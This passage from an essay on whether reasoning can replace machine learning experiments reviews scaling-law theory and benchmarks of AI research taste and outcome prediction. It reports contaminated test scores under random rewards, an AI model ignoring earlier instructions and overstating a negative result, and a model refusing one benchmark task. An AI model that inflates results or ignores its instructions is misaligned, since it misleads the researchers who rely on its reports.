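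For images, *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) predicts the error at each number of training examples, rather than just an exponent, but for kernel regression instead of an ordinary network. The method needs the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together, and a breakdown of the correct labels into simple polynomials of the pixel values. It doesn't require computing a kernel for the data.

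The predictions were accurate on several sets of photographs, including ImageNet. They depend on the distribution of images being close enough to a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Surprisingly, the theory works better for complicated images. It was less accurate on house numbers than on photographs of objects, even less accurate on handwritten digits, and least accurate on tabular data. It also failed when the kernel was too narrow.

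Karkada and colleagues accept that nobody can fully describe a real data distribution mathematically, but they hope that for each kind of learner, a short summary of the data will be enough. This hope has some support beyond kernels. Ordinary three-layer networks learned the polynomials in the order the theory predicted, even though their internal representations changed during training.

### Whether the data set the exponent at all

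Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, disagree with the whole approach. They argue that for large language models, the exponent for the amount of training is about 1/3 regardless of the text. They attribute this to softmax, the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the network's predictions become more confident, softmax shrinks the gradients, which slows learning in a predictable way. They also argue that the other parts of the reducible loss fall in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth.

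If Liu and Gore are right, a theorist can derive the exponents without measuring any text. They report that existing results are consistent with their view. When they fitted the exponent freely to four models from the public Pythia family, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the original paper gave 0.28 and a later reanalysis gave 0.37. But these are fits to old data, and Liu and Gore call their view a hypothesis that needs more verification.

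Even on their account, the data affect the coefficients, such as A in the formula above. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is the cube of a ratio of two coefficients, so overestimating the ratio of coefficients by 10% raises the recommended number of tokens per parameter by 33%. They conclude that researchers should measure the coefficients carefully.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained a small Transformer to predict the next step of a random walk on a random network of about 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed one, so scaling laws do not always inherit their shape from a power law in the data.

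They then trained small Transformers on increasingly realistic language. The exponent for model size was 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.55 on text from a one-layer Transformer, and about 0.5 on real web text. The exponent for the amount of data stayed close to 0.5 throughout. Simplifying the language therefore made extra parameters help much more but hardly changed how much extra text helped. The training set-up seemed to matter too, since the model-size exponent for real text was only about 0.35 without μP, a set of rules for scaling step sizes with width.

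| Source | Exponent for the amount of text | Extra text needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, predicted from text statistics | 0.14 to 0.19 | 42 to 136 times |
| Liu and Gore, predicted from softmax | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, measured in small models | About 0.5 | 4 times |

Some of the disagreement may come from how people fit the curves. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit can make an exponent look about half its true size, and they think this affected well-known early results. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training and settle near 1/3 later. That could reconcile the two theories, but someone planning a training run would still need to know in advance which one applied.

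### Where in-context learning comes from

A change in the data can also affect a model's abilities. In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Researchers noticed it in GPT-3 in 2020, though nobody had trained the model specifically to do it.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues looked for the cause of in-context learning. They trained small networks on sequences of labeled handwritten characters, then tested them on unfamiliar characters whose labels they could learn only from examples in the same sequence. The ability appeared when the training data were bursty, meaning that the same kind of character came up several times close together instead of being spread evenly. It also required many rare characters, and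 it was stronger when a character's label could change from one sequence to another.

Natural text has similar properties. A name that appears once in a news story usually appears again soon, most words are rare, and many words change meaning with context. Word frequencies also follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. When the characters' frequencies were skewed this way, a single network could both memorise labels and learn new ones from context.

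The same data didn't produce in-context learning in recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. A researcher would therefore have needed the right facts about both the data and the architecture to predict in-context learning. One can count bursts and rare words in a text without training a network, but Chan and colleagues learned that these properties mattered by training networks on data with and without them.

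### Random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues showed that a sensible deduction can fail badly when a model's history is unknown. Companies often improve a language model's mathematics by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding it for correct solutions. Shao's team instead gave the rewards at random. Right and wrong answers were then equally likely to be rewarded, so one would expect the updates to cancel out and the model to learn nothing.

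According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the standard MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo2 families, and sometimes made them worse. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

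Shao and colleagues thought the explanation was clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model. Clipping can bias updates towards what the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model tended to reason by writing code, which helps with mathematics.

Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test during earlier training (contamination). When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this account and proposes that random rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

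Both explanations are uncertain. A third group found that clipping has too small an effect for a model to learn from, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the Qwen mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, so studies that use different prompts may start from quite different scores.

The memorisation test is strong evidence that the MATH-500 scores were unreliable. If contamination accounts for most of the gain, the original deduction was roughly right, and random rewards taught the model little mathematics. A sceptical researcher could have discovered the memorisation without a training run, by prompting the model with partial problems. But they couldn't have deduced it from the training algorithm, and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, hasn't published the training data.

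*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that models early in training barely improved with either correct or random rewards, while later ones improved only with correct rewards. In mid-training, a stage after the main training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. So the same reward method can help very little or a great deal, depending on what the model has already learned.

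### Measuring the data once

Even if some measurement is necessary, researchers may not have to keep running experiments forever. They could measure the relevant statistics of text or images once and derive the rest, just as astronomers measured the Sun's mass and then used it to calculate the orbit of any planet. This is the best reply to the argument from data, and parts of this approach already work.

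Some of the measurements take very little compute. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated artificial languages of varying complexity and found that how well gzip, a common file-compression program, compressed them could predict how their scaling laws would differ. Data that was harder to compress called for more training data relative to parameters. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, used word frequencies to derive scaling laws for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

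| Statistic | How researchers measured it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between distant tokens | Counting | With the next row, how loss falls with more text |
| Uncertainty at each length of context | Training language models | With the row above, how loss falls with more text |
| Covariance of pixels, with a breakdown of the labels | Direct calculation | Learning curves for kernel regression |
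| Word frequencies | Counting | Scaling laws for a toy language model |
| Compressibility | Running gzip | How scaling laws differ between artificial languages |
| Dimension of the data | Examining trained networks | A minimum for the scaling exponent |

The second row is a problem for the reply. Nobody can count how often each word follows every possible passage of 20 words, because nearly all such passages occur only once or never. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore trained models on increasing amounts of text and took γ from the model trained on the most text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) also uses trained language models to estimate this kind of uncertainty. Predicting how loss falls on a text collection saves little training if a researcher must first train on the whole collection.

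But γ was nearly the same for several architectures, including some that weren't Transformers. If that holds more widely, one careful measurement could serve everyone who uses the same text. If companies keep changing their data mixture, though, each new mixture might need its own measurement.

Image statistics are easier to measure, but they can be hard to use. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes how contrast varies with scale in much the same way across quite different collections of photographs. When Daniel Ruderman converted his greyscale photographs to pure black and white, an exponent describing this pattern changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

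A related statistic is how quickly the components of the pixel covariance shrink. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) puts this rate at 1.0 to 1.2 for natural images. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) gets 1.35 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and warns that the figure depends on which components one includes. In the toy model, the rate is 1 + *a*, so halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data at a rate of 1.1 but about seven times as much at 1.35. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* also has to multiply *a* by a factor that varies with the network's architecture, and it infers that factor from measured performance.

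Even perfect measurements of this kind wouldn't settle many of the questions that researchers run experiments to answer. Sharma and Kaplan note that LSTMs and Transformers scale with nearly the same exponent over a wide range of sizes, with losses that differ by a constant factor. Liu and Gore say that switching from Adam to Muon also seems to change the constant but leave the exponent about the same. Cagnetta and colleagues raise the possibility, which they haven't tested, that a broad class of deep architectures shares the same exponents and differs only in the constants. If so, the statistics of the data would predict the shared exponents but not the constants, which a researcher choosing between two designs wants to know.

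Knowing the structure of the data can sometimes help with that choice too. In earlier work on artificial languages with a nested structure, Cagnetta and colleagues found that convolutional networks can learn from less data than Transformers. Convolutional networks apply the same operation at every position, which suits data in which the same rules apply everywhere. The researchers caution that the advantage may not carry over to natural language.

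The largest gap is that none of the statistics in the table predicts when a model will gain abilities other than next-token prediction, such as writing a working program, following instructions or carrying out a long calculation without mistakes. Chan and colleagues come closest, having identified conditions that favour in-context learning in small networks, but they didn't provide a formula for how well a language model will do it. Loss can't be used to measure these abilities, because training on text that is easier to predict doesn't necessarily make a model more capable, as Hugging Face found with Wikipedia.

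## Tests of how much experimental compute good judgement saves

A researcher who can't settle a question from theory or from the statistics of the data has to run experiments, but good judgement can reduce the compute those experiments use. Jaffe and Sherburn measured that saving in TasteVal by giving AI models and human experts the same machine learning problems, equipment and AI programmer.

### How TasteVal compares researchers

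TasteVal has eight tasks on topics such as choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar, unused one. In it, the researcher starts with about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss on clean text, with each language weighted equally.

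The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. Anyone can work out from the scoring rule that Zulu should get far more than its natural share, but finding out how many repeats still help, or how strictly to filter out spam, takes experiments.

Researchers describe their experiments to Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which does all the programming. A monitoring model rejects descriptions so vague that Opus would have to make research decisions. After each experiment, the researcher sees a score on one dataset, but the final result depends on a separate dataset that the researcher never sees.

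Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for the models.

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the compute multiplier at the final score of the weaker run. If a model takes 20 GPU hours to reach the score the expert ended with after 40, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead ends its 40 hours at a score the expert reached in 4, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. They ran each model six times per task and took a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 1 on another averages to 2.

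This comparison works poorly when one side is much better than the other. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0, an earlier Anthropic model, and converted the results into expert units. They calculated the conversion rate from models close enough in ability to be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The rate varied up to ninefold between tasks, so the figures for the best models are less direct than the simple example suggests.

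### How much compute the best models saved

The table gives results for some of the 20 models. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's result gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
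| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human experts | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

At face value, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 GPU hours to match a result that took the best experts 40, but the interval runs from 9 to 35 hours. It is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, but its multiplier hardly changes (2.25) when Jaffe and Sherburn score everyone on the other seven.

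The experts may have been better than their results suggest. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the description was incomplete. The rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, but they took up the experts' time and attention.

Poor judgement wasted a lot of computing. The experts needed an estimated 7% of o1's computing, about 3 GPU hours, to match its final score. This roughly 14-fold gap is much larger than the gap between the experts and Opus 5.5. Older models such as o1 often kept their first working solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Judgement therefore saves computing in machine learning, but the best model still used a substantial fraction of the computing the experts did.

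The saving is worth little money at this scale. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on an H100 at $2.50, so cutting 40 hours to 17 saves about $57. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282 in total, and an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Chip time made up at most $100 of each. A multiplier of 2.3 would save far more money on experiments that use thousands of chips, but TasteVal includes none.

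### Why one trend is so much faster than the other

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can hold because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert's score is 0.90 after 10 hours and rises by 0.05 each time the hours double, and that an older and a newer model follow the same curve at different speeds:

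| | Reaches 0.90 | Reaches 1.00 | Score after 40 hours | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 hours | Not within the budget | 0.90 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Expert | 10 hours | 40 hours | 1.00 | 1 |
| Newer model | 5 hours | 20 hours | 1.05 | 40/20 = 2 |

The newer model's multiplier is eight times the older model's, but its final score is only 17% higher.

The real figures look similar. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about tenfold and the final score roughly tripled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose by only about 60%. This would be expected if further gains take more and more computing as scores approach the experts' level. Some of the apparent acceleration since December 2025 may therefore reflect the shape of the experts' learning curves rather than a sudden improvement in the models' judgement.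 But the final scores are too uncertain to rule out a real acceleration.

The trend in the multiplier matters to a company that wants the same result with less computing, while the trend in the final score matters to one that has a fixed supply of chips and wants the best possible result. Opus 5.5's final score is 14% ahead of the experts'.

### Combining known methods

To see whether the models were inventing anything, Jaffe and Sherburn had another Anthropic model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and label 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. It could call a submission:

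- **tuned**, if it followed an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings;
- **composed**, if it combined published methods in a way that nobody had published;
- **modified**, if it changed the structure of at least one published method;
- **invented**, if at least one structural part was new to the literature.

It labelled none of the 540 as invented, and it found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs. Most submissions were labelled as tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 and as composed in runs above that. Submissions labelled as modified were rare until the more recent models.

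The human experts didn't invent anything either. Under the same labelling, 20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have beaten them by choosing and combining known methods more efficiently, and other people had already run the experiments that produced those methods.

Ramanujan's partition formulas, by contrast, were new. But the result leaves open whether invention can save compute, because a researcher with forty GPU hours and a problem where standard methods already work well has little reason to try something untested. The labels also come from an AI model, which may have missed an obscure paper or treated a superficial resemblance as a match.

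### More thinking between experiments

If thought can replace experiments, a model that thinks longer should need less experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, and its multiplier rose from 0.58 to 0.97 to 1.29. They then required it to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

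On the six tasks in this comparison, the extra thinking raised Opus 5.0's efficiency to 1.38 times its level at the highest ordinary setting. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be a doubling or a slight loss. The total cost per run rose by 53%, which is poor value when experiments are this cheap but could be very good value if each experiment cost $10,000 and the thinking cost the same.

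The transcripts suggest how the extra thinking may have helped. Before an experiment, Opus 5.0 often wrote down a numerical prediction, a skill Jaffe and Sherburn also tested separately, and listed the conditions under which it would stop it. It cancelled an average of 3.4 experiments per run, compared with about 1.3 at its highest ordinary setting. This fits Davidson's argument that abundant thought would let researchers abandon unpromising experiments early. But the model also searched the literature much more widely, so any gain may have come partly from other people's results rather than its own reasoning.

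### Knowing when a result is real

The strongest human experts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that spread. The models seldom did this. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time.

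Measuring the spread uses some compute at the start to avoid wasting more on false leads. In Shazeer's comparison of activation functions, for example, someone who didn't know the spread might have spent days following up the tiny difference between ReLU and Swish. The models did well on TasteVal without measuring it, perhaps because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. Skipping this step would probably do more harm in research with noisier results or smaller effects.

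The tasks are also unusually convenient because scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and the visible score is a good guide to the hidden one. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the visible score. They told the model that a score existed but not how they calculated it, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress.

Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score while they worked. Opus 5.0 often tested itself on public data that resembled its guess about the hidden data, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly held back part of its own training data for testing, and the results often predicted the real score badly.

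Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that results from small, quickly scored problems set in advance may not carry over to research at the largest companies. Outsiders can't inspect the secret tasks. Kokotajlo, who expects taste to matter a great deal, also helped with the design. These limitations don't make the results wrong, but people with different expectations should repeat the test on other tasks.

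### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on research questions whose answers no program could score. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first was how a language model's personas are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is getting a different kind of data than before.

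Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own inference and a separate budget for chips. It reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded Opus's two as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

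The authors found the system's first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. It made its mistakes when testing them. It used small data sets that it had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when the results were disappointing. On personas, it had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. On tables, it ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and then wrote a paper claiming that no approach of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

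These experiments used little compute, but they didn't save any, because the system drew the wrong conclusion from them. Hugging Face's rule of dropping changes that do harm in a small run doesn't extend to a new hypothesis that fails on a handful of unsuitable examples. A researcher needs judgement to tell these situations apart, and Opus 4.8 didn't show it here.

The same model came close to the experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84 and a final score of 1.01. The missing score probably explains much of the difference, because a score lets a model discover that an approach is poor and try another. Without one, it has to decide for itself what would count as good evidence. AI reviewers raised many of the problems with Opus 4.8's work that the human experts later found, but the model mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

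TasteVal also forces models to keep going until their budget runs out. Kirgis and colleagues only encouraged Opus 4.8 to use its budget, and it left more than half of the $3,000 unspent on both questions. They repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for developing the best one. GPT-5.6 Sol found better data than Opus 4.8 did, but still made no new contribution.

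Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the project's leading researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. More time might not have helped a system that stopped early, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 might do better.

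Choosing between research proposals is another part of taste that TasteVal leaves out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and about 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would have worked.

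### Where research taste comes from

People seem to acquire taste from experiments, which is a more basic reason to doubt that taste can replace them for long. A researcher sees many experiments succeed and fail, either directly or through colleagues, and gradually learns which ones are worth running. Ramanujan may have learned in a similar way over his years of filling notebooks. On this view, a laboratory that runs fewer experiments saves compute now but learns less about how to choose its next ones.

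Taste also goes out of date. Someone who spent years learning how to train LSTMs had to relearn a good deal when Transformers replaced them. General habits, such as changing one thing at a time, carry over to a new field or method, but knowing which change is likely to matter usually doesn't. Machine learning changes quickly, so researchers need to keep running new experiments just to maintain their judgement.

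Thinking longer about each experiment helps, but probably with diminishing returns. Suppose a researcher comes up with ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, and can always recognise the best one. The best of 10 ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea. The best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. Real researchers can do better by building on their earlier ideas. But they can't always recognise the best idea, and the ability to do so is part of taste.

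The best reply is that AI systems could gather experience much faster than people do. A human researcher learns mainly from one career and from what others write down, whereas thousands of copies of an AI model could share all their experience, including the failures that people seldom publish. Opus 5.5 proposed about 1,000 experiments across its 42 TasteVal runs. At ten a week, a person would need about two years to run that many. An AI system might also learn more from each experiment, as Kokotajlo expects of a better mind, which would improve its taste faster with the same amount of compute.

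TasteVal doesn't test this, because each run is a separate attempt and the copies don't share what they learn. Other evidence suggests that current models are poor at accumulating experience while they work. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 acknowledged instructions at the start and ignored them days later. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but didn't improve.

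Companies can get round this by training the next model on the records of earlier experiments, much as AlphaProof learned from its successful proofs. Jaffe and Sherburn think the progress they measured may be a by-product of models becoming more capable in general. If so, companies that train for experimental taste directly might see it improve even faster. But somebody still has to pay for the experiments that provide the experience. Copies of a model can pool what they learn from millions of small experiments, but even the richest company has only a few of its largest training runs to learn from.

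## Tests of predicting an experiment's result without running it

A researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Tests of prediction therefore measure fairly directly how far thought can replace experiments. Theory can predict some things about a neural network before training, but for most proposed changes a person or a language model has to judge what the change will do.

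### Guessing the next score

Each TasteVal run produced a series of scored experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, from 120 runs on four tasks. For each prediction, they gave the model the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same run with their results.

The tasks use different scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Suppose a run began with scores of 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.78. The changes are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, which average 0.04. If a model predicts 0.79 for the next experiment and the true score is 0.81, its scaled error is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very inaccurate predictions couldn't dominate the average.

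| Prediction | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run's last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| The best models | About 0.41 |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.211 |

The noise floor is the prediction error that would remain if someone knew each experiment's average result exactly, because scores vary between repeats of an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it by running 24 experiments nine more times each with new random seeds. The true floor is probably higher than this estimate, because the AI programmer can also implement the same description in slightly different ways.

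The models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the noise floor. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that future models will close 90% of it by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. This forecast only extends a trend, and they drew the curve to level off at the noise floor, which assumes that models will eventually predict almost as well as the noise allows.

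The earlier results make the task much easier. Every experiment had at least two scored predecessors, and a model given a score of 0.78 can predict that a small adjustment will produce a similar score. The test therefore measures how well models extrapolate from experiments that have already been run. A low average error also doesn't show that a model can identify the rare experiment that will produce a large jump in the score.

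### Predicting from one starting score

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave models less information. They had AI models propose 288 changes to small machine learning programs for eight past Kaggle competitions (public data-science contests). They asked for half of the changes to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, and for all of them to sound reasonable. The researchers ran each change once, then asked five models to predict the new score from the task, the code, its current score and the proposed change.

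Failed runs or unusable predictions ruled out 19 ideas. On the other 269, Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time and accounting for 49% of the variation in the results. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time and accounted for 13% of the variation. If predictions and results follow bell curves, picking the idea that Opus 5.5 rates highest in a large batch would give about 70% of the gain from picking the best one.

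Opus 5.5's accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Its predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in results on a task about toxic comments but only 39% on one about dog breeds. For the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed increasing a penalty on large parameters tenfold, as a change that would do harm. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

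Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of 1 standard deviation, the real change averages about 0.8, so its predictions are slightly too large if anything. They conclude that all five models underestimate large effects, because a real change of 2 standard deviations corresponds to a predicted change of only about 1.2 for Opus 5.5. But any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would show this pattern, because its predictions vary less than the results do.

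The 82% may also overstate how well results can be predicted. Half the ideas were meant to make performance worse, and these are probably easier to pick out than the bad ideas among serious attempts at improvement. Each program also had to finish within 15 minutes, so a researcher could easily have run the experiments.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested predictions about published research. They used a language model to extract ideas and results from conference papers, then paired ideas that the same paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The winner of each pair was the idea that did better on most of at least three tests. The descriptions of the ideas left out the results, and student annotators checked all 1,585 test pairs against the papers.

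Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers. The trained model picked the winning idea in 77% of the test pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. The untrained models may be slightly better at this than their scores suggest, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and marked a model wrong if it changed its answer. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule.

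They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave them 45 especially difficult pairs:

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts did no better than guessing, although most had published on the topic. They spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and a difference of seven pairs is small. But the result still counts against the view that experienced people can usually tell which idea will work.

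The main worry with testing on published research is that the model may already have had access to the results. Each test pair therefore included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the model relied on superficial features of the ideas. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They then tested 289 other features, such as how mathematical an idea sounded. On average, the model was right 81% of the time when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 69% when it wasn't, so it may use such features somewhat but doesn't depend on them.

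Because published papers leave out most failures, Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) has since reported that cheaper models can match or beat leading ones at such comparisons after similar training. Its data also cover only natural language processing and come from public leaderboards that may contain errors.

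### Ratings before and after the experiments

Researchers usually judge an idea by how promising it sounds. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once the ideas are carried out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, some written by human experts and the others by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already rated the ideas from their descriptions. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. New reviewers rated each finished project from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a human or the system had written the idea.

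| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher on every measure before the experiments were run and slightly lower on every measure afterwards, though the final differences could be due to chance. Using the early ratings to decide what to run would have favoured the AI ideas and gained nothing. Average ratings for the human ideas stayed stable, but early and late ratings were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the stable averages don't show that reviewers judged individual human ideas accurately.

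The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked, without judging whether it would. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, or that it took too much computing power.

The reviewers gave opinions about quality, which is a less direct test than predicting a score. The AI system is also old, and current models may have better ideas. But reviewers who overrated its ideas would probably also overrate any other idea that sounds better than it is.

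### What a screen saves and what it loses

An imperfect predictor can still save a lot of computing. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which 10 would succeed, and runs only those a predictor selects. If the predictor is 64% accurate on both good and bad ideas, it selects on average 6.4 of the 10 good ones and 32.4 of the 90 bad ones, so the laboratory gets 6.4 successes from 38.8 runs.

| Predictor's accuracy | Runs | Successes found | Good ideas discarded | Runs per success |
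|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 64% | 38.8 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 77% | 28.4 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The accuracies of 64% and 77% match results from Wen and colleagues, but their model chose between two ideas, which is easier than judging one alone. If the model's judgements follow bell curves, picking a good idea over a bad one 64% of the time corresponds to an accuracy of only about 60% on single ideas. At that accuracy, the laboratory would need seven runs per success.

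The discarded ideas matter little if new ones are easy to come up with. A laboratory that wants 10 successes could start with about 156 ideas and run 61 of them, instead of starting with 100 and running them all. But if one idea is worth more than all the others together, as the Transformer arguably was, a 36% chance of discarding it is a large risk to take to save some runs.

Screening also works less well when success is rare. If only one idea in 100 succeeds, a laboratory using a predictor with 90% accuracy needs 12 runs per success on average, because the predictor approves 11 bad ideas for every good one. In all these cases, the laboratory still runs every idea the predictor approves. It would have to trust the predictor's approval as much as a measurement to skip those runs.

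### Training on tens of thousands of results

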